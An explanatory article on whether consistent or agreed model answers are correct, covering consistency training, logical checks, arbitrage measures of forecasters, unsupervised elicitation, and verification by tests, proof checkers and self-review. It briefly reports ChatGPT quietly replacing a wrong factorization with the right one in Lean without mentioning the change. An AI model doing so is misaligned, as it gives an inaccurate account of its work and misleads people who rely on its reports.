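Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer that the model gives 10% of the time without the suggestion and 60% of the time with it. Successful training removes this 50-point shift by bringing the 60% down to 10%, which eliminates most of the errors. Now suppose the user suggests walking to the car wash, and the model wrongly says "walk" 90% of the time without the suggestion and 98% with it. Successful training reduces the shift from 8 points to 0, but the model is still wrong 90% of the time. Training teaches the model to answer as it would without the suggestion, so it doesn't correct errors the model makes either way. Finding those errors requires a separate accuracy test, which the same paper includes.

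Some cues should change the answer. If a user asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash, adding "my car is already at the car wash" makes walking sensible. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, a 2026 paper, reports in its title that consistency training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which ones should change the answer.

### Consistency scores after training

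In the example with 100 questions, a run of ten identical answers multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 88 before training, but didn't change the odds after training. Real training rarely goes that far on every question, but any training that makes wrong answers more stable weakens the evidence from repeated answers unless right answers gain at least as much stability. A tester therefore can't reuse error rates measured before training and has to measure how often the new model's stable answers are wrong.

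The type of training determines which consistency test loses the most value. Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers mainly weakens tests that repeat the same question, while training it to ignore cues, such as a user's opinion, weakens tests that add those cues. A model that has learned to ignore users' opinions may still change its answer when someone reorders the options, so reordering can still expose errors. If a developer does not disclose how it trained a model, readers can't tell from a high consistency score alone whether it reflects knowledge or just training for consistency.

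## Can checks between related questions catch a repeated error?

Even if a model is trained to repeat its answers, its answers to different questions may still contradict one another. In a *logical consistency check*, the tester asks several questions whose right answers constrain one another and looks for answers that can't all be true.

A model might always answer "walk" to the car-wash question. The tester can also ask where a car has to be for a car wash to clean it, and where the car will be if its owner walks to the car wash. If the model answers "at the car wash" and "at home", its three answers conflict, even if it repeats each one every time.

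A check of this kind also exposes the child's subtraction bug. The child wrote 35 for 42 − 17, but 35 + 17 is 52, not 42. The check works because the child adds correctly, so the bug affects only one of the two answers. Misconceptions are harder to catch. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may also place the Australian parliament there, so its two wrong answers are consistent.

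If answers to related questions contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Consistency alone doesn't show that the answers are right, because false statements can also be consistent with each other.

### Chess, forecasting and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for models that outperform people, where nobody can provide the correct answers. The checks are a form of metamorphic testing. For example, a forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

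One of their subjects was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The researchers compared its ratings of positions that should have the same value:

| Comparison | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or mirrored (no pawns or castling) | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
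| Before and after the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| The two players' positions swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring on about 180 of 200,000 boards (0.09%). In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chances at 0%. The two estimates alone don't show which was wrong, but a chess player can tell from the board, because the move gives White a chance to checkmate.

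Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved boards to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so the failure rate depends partly on how hard the tester looks. The failure rate is also a poor measure of overall strength, since this engine beats everyone who could spot its contradictions. An engine that turned every board to a standard orientation before rating it would always pass the rotation check, but its ratings could be as wrong as before.

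Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models at the time. Both forecast sporting records that got worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant bail after the researchers added crimes to the defendant's criminal history.

### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives the Democratic and the Republican candidate each a 60% chance of winning the same election, and must buy and sell bets at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster one ticket on each candidate for 60 cents. Each ticket pays $1 if its candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. A guaranteed profit like this is called *arbitrage* in finance, and philosophers call the set of bets a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a trader can make a Dutch book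 against a set of probabilities if and only if those probabilities break the laws of probability. Probabilities that obey the laws are called *coherent*.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the size of the guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. In their version, a trader who moves the price of an event from p to q gains ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. If the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its not happening, the best guaranteed profit is

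profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the two roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which add up to 0.995, and the profit is about 0.01. The trader earns it by moving the prices to 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 90%, which is also ten points away from 100%, but the profit is about 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

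The researchers counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed on 58% of the pairs made up of a question from a forecasting website and its negation.

They then asked whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. For six of the ten checks, the table shows how strongly forecasters' arbitrage losses correlated with their Brier scores, and whether a forecaster who always says 50% would pass the check. In the table, F is the stated probability.

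| Rule | Website questions | News questions | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |

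Across all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second measure, which allows for random noise in the forecasts, gave 0.85 and 0.66.

These figures come from forecasters built on only eight models, and some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so the arbitrage measure predicted accuracy only somewhat better than an exam unrelated to forecasting.

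### The forecaster who always says 50%

A forecaster can know nothing and still pass seven of the ten checks by answering 50% to every yes/no question. The answers to a question and its negation then add up to 100%, so the formula gives a profit of exactly 0. The forecaster fails the other three checks because they require different probabilities for different questions. For example, if P and "Q given P" both have a probability of 50%, "P and Q" must have 25%. On the news questions, those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy, perhaps because hedging doesn't help a forecaster pass them.

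Even with more checks, consistent answers can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster treats every basic event as a separate coin toss. It gives each event a 50% chance of happening, and for any two events it gives a 25% chance that both happen and a 75% chance that at least one does. It can pass all ten checks by doing some arithmetic, without knowing anything about the world. Completely certain forecasts can be just as coherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

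Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini a question along with its negation or a paraphrase, then replaced the first answer with the trader's corrected price. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

This result seems to conflict with a theorem. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends a proof that moving to the nearest coherent probabilities always reduces the total squared error, whatever happens. In the example above, 50% and 60% become 45% and 55%:

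| | Error on the question | Error on its negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens, before correction | 0.2500 | 0.3600 | 0.6100 |
| Event happens, after correction | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.6050 |
| Event doesn't happen, before correction | 0.2500 | 0.1600 | 0.4100 |
| Event doesn't happen, after correction | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.4050 |

The total falls by 0.005 either way, as the theorem implies. But if the event happens, the forecast for the original question gets worse. A user who cares only about that question is not guaranteed a gain, and the guaranteed gain on the pair is tiny.

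Dragonevskiy also trained small models against a trader who profits from their contradictions. This cut the profit the trader could guarantee by betting on a statement and its negation by a factor of about 100, but in half of the runs the model collapsed into giving uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term to the training objective prevented this. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was almost perfectly coherent, but it was also almost maximally confident on most items. Dragonevskiy attributes part of the coherence to overconfidence and reports that the training did not reduce factual hallucination.

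### Repeated answers that contradict each other

Logical checks find faults that repetition misses. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return. That return could fall into one of four ranges, and they asked separately about each range and every combination, 14 questions in all. They computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee for each dollar staked.

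In one case, a model gave 40.00% to the range just below zero and 38.33% to the range just above it, which add up to 78.33%, but it gave 81.67% to the two ranges together. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination is certain to make 1.1 cents.

The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, lost an average of 0.2 cents per dollar. For 95% of the questions, it gave the same answer in all five passes, so a repeated-query test would have found almost no inconsistency. Yet on 48 of 100 combinations of stock and date, a trader could guarantee a profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar. Averaging the five answers helped little because there was little random variation to remove.

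The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, lost 20 cents per dollar. Models that lost less also tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models may have seen the outcomes in training. As in Mancoridis and Hitzig's study of medical mistakes, a user can't tell from a correlation across models which of one model's answers to doubt.

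The way the tester asks the questions strongly affects how consistent the answers are. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, its contradictions almost disappeared, which is another reason for a tester to put each question in a new conversation. Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence, and it rose much more when the person asking said their gut feeling was 70% than when they mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the results also depended on how the researchers obtained the probability. Qwen3.8-27B's violation of the negation rule was 0.293 when they took the probability from the model's first token and 0.122 when the model stated it in words.

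*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether nine models could stand in for human survey respondents, also found that a model can repeat its answers reliably and still contradict itself. On personality questionnaires, Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer to a repeated item about 93% of the time, compared with 73% for people. But it put opposite statements on the same side of the scale about 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people. For example, it might agree that it is talkative and also that it is quiet.

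Chidichimo and colleagues point out that such answers need not be a logical contradiction, because a person can be talkative with friends and quiet at work. A tendency to agree with any statement could produce both of Scout's figures, since the model would agree with an item each time and also with its opposite. The questionnaire has no answer key, so the study uses the human rates as the target and counts too much consistency as a fault. On another task, about 48% of people, but none of the models, reported less belief in a claim at some point as the stated scientific agreement rose.

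Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models to compare every pair of items in a list, such as which of two American cities is further east. They scored the answers by how many would have to change for all of them to fit a single order, from 0% (no contradictions) to 100% (the maximum). On three lists of 20 things with dates, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1% and 10% and GPT-4o between 1% and 14%. Several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored above 50% on at least one list. In a separate test on a family tree, DeepSeek-R1 concluded that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

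A model could score 0%, meaning its answers never contradict each other, and still get the order wrong. For example, a model that swapped east and west in every answer would be consistent but wrong every time. Lin and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that consistently places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre.

Contradictions also depend on disagreement in the training text. Dragonevskiy proves this for a simple case in which half of the writers assert a claim and half deny it. Suppose the first group writes 80% of the formal texts and the second writes 80% of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 80% when the question is formal and 20% when it is informal, and a trader betting at those odds can profit from the gap. If both groups believed the same falsehood, the model would give it a high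 probability in either style, and the gap, which was the only sign of error, would disappear.

### When a check can certify an answer

In some cases, checks between answers come close to proving that a program is right. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, studied programs that a tester can check by comparing their outputs on related inputs. Suppose a program f should double whole numbers. The right outputs satisfy

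f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

A faulty program that triples its input instead of doubling it also passes. For 3 and 4 it returns 9 and 12, and for 7 it returns 21, which equals 9 + 12. It passes for every other pair of numbers too, because 3(x + y) = 3x + 3y. But checking one known value, f(1) = 2, reveals the error, since the faulty program returns 3.

That one value is enough because any program that obeys the relation everywhere multiplies its input by a constant, and f(1) is that constant. If f(1) = 2, then f(2) = f(1) + f(1) = 4, f(3) = f(2) + f(1) = 6, and so on for every positive whole number.

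A tester can't try every pair, but random pairs are enough to show that a program obeys the relation almost everywhere. *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) gives the guarantee for computer arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed limit. If every function that obeys the relation disagrees with the program on at least a share δ of inputs, a random pair reveals a violation with a probability of at least δ/2 or about 1/6, whichever is smaller. For δ = 10%, that is at least 5% per pair, so 59 random pairs reveal a violation at least 95% of the time.

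Checking a known value can also miss an error. A program meant to double numbers might triple everything except 1, for which it correctly returns 2. The tester can catch this error by picking a random number r and computing f(1 + r) − f(r), which should be 2 but is nearly always 3 for this program.

Related questions can also be used to correct a repeated error. Suppose a program f is meant to double its input but is wrong on 10% of inputs, and always returns 11 for 5. Asking for f(5) again will never help. But f(5 + r) − f(r) is right whenever both terms are right, which happens for at least 80% of the choices of r. A majority vote over many values of r then gives 10. The vote works because each value of r gives the program different questions, and it answers most of them correctly.

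The method needs a relation that few functions satisfy and an *anchor*, a fact from outside the program that identifies the right function among them. Checks on language models usually lack such a relation, and often lack an anchor too. Twenty cities can be ordered from west to east in about 2.4 quintillion ways, all of which pass Lin and colleagues' check. Knowing that New York is east of Los Angeles rules out half of these, including the true order reversed, but leaves 1.2 quintillion.

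### Looking for truth inside a model

Several research groups have tried to use coherence to find out what a model "knows" without an answer key. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search*. It turns each yes/no question into two texts, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and runs both through the model. A simple probe then reads the model's internal state and gives each text a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

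loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first term is 0 if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 50% would meet that condition, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0 whether the probabilities are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so it can't show which side is true. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings in their evaluation and reported the more accurate one.

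Across five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. This suggests that the probe can find correct information even when the model's output is wrong.

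They had argued that few features of a model besides truth would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy them. Take the property of having an even number of words. If the probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 to every question that has it, and the reverse to every other question, both terms are 0. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the work on semantic entropy.)

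The theorem shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to see whether training would find them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that contained film reviews. Many of the trained probes then sorted the reviews by the added word, and accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance. In another experiment, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion. The method finds whichever feature is most prominent, which is sometimes truth. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of the original results in which a standard technique with no consistency term did 97% to 98% as well, so logical consistency seems to have contributed little to the original success.

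Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger condition. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, searches for a set of true/false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly labels one more example, repairs any contradictions this causes, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

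After training on its own labels, Llama 3.1 70B was 90.9% accurate on *TruthfulQA*, the test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% after training on the true labels and 63.0% with contrast-consistent search. So coherence can help a model avoid falsehoods that are common in its training text, if it has also learned what distinguishes them from the truth.

The logical rules again helped only modestly. Removing them made the results on *TruthfulQA* only moderately worse. They mainly stopped the search from giving every example the same label, which happened almost every time without them on a task about comparing two replies. Wen and colleagues credit most of the success to mutual predictability.

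This method has some connection to the truth, because the model has learned from its training text which sorts of statement people call true. But that connection is only as reliable as what the model has learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of improvement succeeds when the model's prior expectations closely approximate the process that produced the data. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, which the model had no way of knowing, the method did no better than chance. People can also be consistently wrong. When five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written, their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, while the method was about 80% accurate.

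Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well such methods work when something else is more prominent than truth. They used contrast-consistent search, other methods, and a substitute for internal coherence maximization that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about as accurate. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. The paper's other two challenges were training sets with mostly correct examples and questions with no definite answer. No method was reliable on any of the three, and combining several methods helped only partly.

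### Does coherence make truth more likely?

Philosophers debated this question long before language models existed. *Coherentists* hold that people's beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, without any foundation of certain facts. An old objection is that a good novel can be as coherent as a history book. Laurence BonJour replied in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that a system of beliefs must also keep taking in new observations. He argued that if it stays coherent for a long time while doing so, the best explanation is that it is roughly true.

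BonJour used the philosopher C. I. Lewis's example of witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis thought their agreement could make the story very probable even if no single witness was reliable. BonJour went further and held that the individual reports needed no credibility of their own. Erik Olsson disputed BonJour's claim in *Against Coherence* (2005), and some arithmetic supports his objection.

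Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects is guilty. In the first column, each witness names the guilty person 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. In the second, the witnesses simply guess. In the third, the first witness is right 30% of the time and the others copy the first. The table shows the probability that the suspect they all name is guilty:

| Witnesses who agree | Independent, right 30% of the time | Independent guesses | Copies of one witness |
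|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 62% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 86% | 10% | 30% |

Agreement makes the accusation more probable only if each witness has some credibility and the witnesses don't just copy one another. Even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable, a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, other things being equal. Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), proved that this holds for every measure of coherence.

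A language model's answers usually have some credibility, since models are right about many things, but independence is a harder condition to meet. Answers about Australia's capital and the seat of its parliament may both come from the same mistaken texts, so the second adds little support to the first. By contrast, a subtraction and the addition that checks it use different procedures, so there is no particular reason for an error in one to be matched by an error in the other that would hide it.

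## What does verification add?

*Verification* means checking an answer against something that doesn't depend on what the model tends to say. For example, when a program's outputs satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), comparing one of them with a known value shows whether they are also right. More agreement among answers can't replace this check, as an argument about two imaginary worlds shows.

### Two worlds with the same answers

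Suppose the only obituary of a composer gives her birth year as 1931, and every later article copies it. The obituary may be right, or she may have been born in 1928 and the journalist misread her papers. The web contains the same texts in either case, so training on it produces the same model, which answers "1931" in every sample, regardless of how the question is worded.

A tester wants a rule that decides from the answers whether to accept 1931. The rule might count matching samples, compute semantic entropy, poll twenty models trained on the same web, or look for contradictions. It makes no difference which:

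1. The answers are the same in both worlds.
2. The rule uses only the answers, so it gives the same verdict in both worlds.
3. "Accept" is wrong in the second world, and "reject" is wrong in the first.
4. Every such rule is therefore wrong in one of the two worlds.

Randomizing the rule doesn't help. If it accepts with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one world the rule is wrong at least half the time. A rule that never gives a verdict avoids error, but it withholds a correct date in the first world.

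The composer's birth certificate would settle the question, because the date on it differs between the two worlds.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues similarly conclude from correlated errors that no rule based only on the models' internal signals, such as agreement or confidence, can reliably tell a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one. The two-worlds argument doesn't assume correlated errors, and it applies even to a single model, as long as the model would give the same answers if the truth were different.

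Mathematical and logical truths are the same in every possible world, so for these subjects the argument has to compare two questions instead of two worlds. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of France and always answers "Paris", then is asked ten times whether to walk or drive to a car wash to wash the car and always answers "walk". A rule that only counts matching answers must treat the two sets alike, although the second answer is wrong. A rule that also uses the question could determine that the car has to be at the car wash, but it would then be solving the problem as well as measuring agreement.

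The two worlds need not be equally likely. If someone has checked 200 of the model's consistent birth years against certificates and found 190 right, then 1931 is probably right, by the same Bayes calculation as before. Agreement is then evidence, but the tester knows how strong that evidence is only because of the certificates.

### Six kinds of check

| Check | What it compares the answer with | How it can fail |
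|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A recorded answer | The key is wrong, or the software rejects a right answer in an unexpected format |
| Running code | Expected outputs for chosen inputs | The tests leave out the inputs on which the program fails |
| Proof checker | The rules of logic | The formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Retrieval | A document | The document is wrong, out of date or a copy of the text that misled the model |
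| Experiment | A measurement | The instrument is faulty, or the conditions differ from the ones that matter |
| Expert review | A specialist's judgment | The specialist overlooks the error or shares it |

A verifier can reject a true statement, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or accept a false one, such as that London is (*The Future of Facts*, 2026). Which mistake is more common depends on the kind of check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models during training. Software that compares answers with a key mostly errs by rejecting right ones, for example because the key has "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". On mathematics problems, it almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 7% to 14% of the right ones. On general science questions, it rejected 42% to 65% of the right ones. A researcher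 who uses such software to count stable errors will also count right answers that a model gives every time in a format the software can't match.

Tests of computer code tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. A program that sorts a list but drops repeated numbers passes every test in which no number repeats. When researchers expanded the tests in the HumanEval benchmark by a factor of 80, models' pass@k scores fell by up to 19% to 29%. But more tests aren't always better. In a similar comparison on another benchmark, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were found on inspection to be wrong.

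Retrieval helps verify an answer only if the document could contradict a wrong one. A web search for the composer returns the obituary or one of its copies, so it supports 1931 whether or not that year is correct. Many questions do have a suitable record, and looking it up is safer than asking several models. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that judge whether a citation is genuine. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B gave the same verdict on 894 of 1,119 citations. Both were wrong on 274 of those (31%), mostly because they flagged genuine citations as fake. A library catalogue would probably list many of the works they rejected.

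An experiment's result doesn't depend on the model's tendencies, but it can still be wrong because of errors in the experimental setup. For example, a laboratory could test whether sotorasib binds to KRAS G12C or to G12D and get the wrong result every time because a sample was mislabelled.

### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee of the six, but their scope is narrow. The most widely used in current AI work is Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its *kernel*, a small core program, checks every step. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), which examines a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, distinguishes three ways such a check can fall short. The formal statement may not be the intended one, someone may have bypassed the kernel (by adding an extra axiom, for instance), or the kernel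 or other software may have a defect.

Defects do occur. Before a repair to Lean, a bug let one proof-search command report success without a proof that had passed the ordinary check. According to Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, at least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. But the wrong statement is the failure that careful software can't rule out. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

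for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Someone would notice this mistake because the statement could not be proved. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse, since the proof succeeds. In one benchmark problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe, a pattern had to have no period shorter than N. The formal version also counted 0 as a possible period. Every pattern trivially has period 0, so no pattern could meet the condition, and any conclusion about such patterns was provable. Their automatic search of about 10,000 problems, some of them in several versions, raised 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be harmless, but for 398 the software could certify a defect.

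A verified proof may also cover less than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, by Xena's count. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean checks only the Lean proof, not the text beside it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result,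 so the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's sharper estimate has to check it separately.

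### A flaw in an accepted proof

Human agreement has the same limit as agreement between models, as the history of the classification of finite simple groups shows. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The rewrite took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code.

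The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, the most substantial of them in a component called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). The theorem is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports a different proof of it.

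Mathematicians were right to accept the theorem, even though one of its proofs was flawed. That is a good record for human agreement, and it seems a poor reason to distrust mathematicians. But a mathematician who cites a theorem usually relies on earlier readers, so hundreds of citations may rest on a few careful readings. For 40 years, mathematicians accepted the flawed 1986 argument just as they would have accepted a sound one.

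The Lean version has its own gap, because the definitions behind the statement it proves could be wrong. Understanding that statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents could prove it. This is strong evidence against some mistakes, such as a definition that left a real group off the list, since that would make the theorem false and block the proof. A definition that was too broad might not block it.

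### Can a model check its own answer?

The easiest verifier to set up is the model that gave the answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models of the time to answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. The table shows the percentage of right answers to school word problems (GSM8K) and common-sense questions. For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

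| | First answer | After two reviews | Two reviews with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the answer key, reviewing made every score worse, because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to using a key. The key can produce a large gain even when a model only guesses. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that was wrong and then guessed a different option on each of two further attempts would find the right one half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%.

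These models are long out of date, and they may have changed correct answers because they were prompted to look for problems. More recent tests find the opposite bias, toward accepting wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge each answer in a new conversation. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. When the researchers gave every model the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model wrote them, each was more likely to accept its own. The researchers then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, and found that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors.

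Hiding the first answer didn't help much. When a model solved the problem again from scratch, it made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of the cases it had first gotten wrong. The model checking the answer reads the same picture with the same weaknesses as the model that wrote it, so this kind of review mostly amounts to repeating the query.

### When a model judge adds information

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. It takes some work to find a number x for which x³ + x = 30, but it's easy to confirm that 3 works by computing 27 + 3. A model that can't solve the equation reliably may still check a proposed solution reliably, in which case the check is useful. For questions about an X-ray, checking is often no easier than answering, because confirming that a shadow lies in the left lung takes the same skill as finding it.

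Jin and colleagues tried to make the check easier by narrowing the question. If the first answer is "left lung" and a second attempt gives "right lung", the model gets the image again in a new conversation, without either answer, and reports only which side the shadow is on. A fixed rule then compares the report with the first answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, along with 12% of the right ones. The signal is real but weak, and a hospital would have to decide whether losing that many right answers is acceptable.

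A judge can also add information the author lacked, such as a search result, the output of a program or better knowledge of the subject. Judges help less when the author is a strong model. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 judges with 15 authors, found that judges notice weak models' surface errors, such as self-contradiction, but tend to accept a strong model's well-organised argument even when it carries an early mistake through. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the share of wrong answers a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was judging improved. A judge that did well on an older model may therefore do badly on a newer one, and only a test on the newer model's own errors would show this.

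### Writing proofs and judging them

Skill at producing right answers doesn't guarantee skill at recognising them. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked models to write proofs for 245 university-level problems, and to judge 888 proofs that experts had marked. The last column divides the second by the third, which gives the factor by which a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid:

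| Model | Undergraduate proofs written correctly | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |
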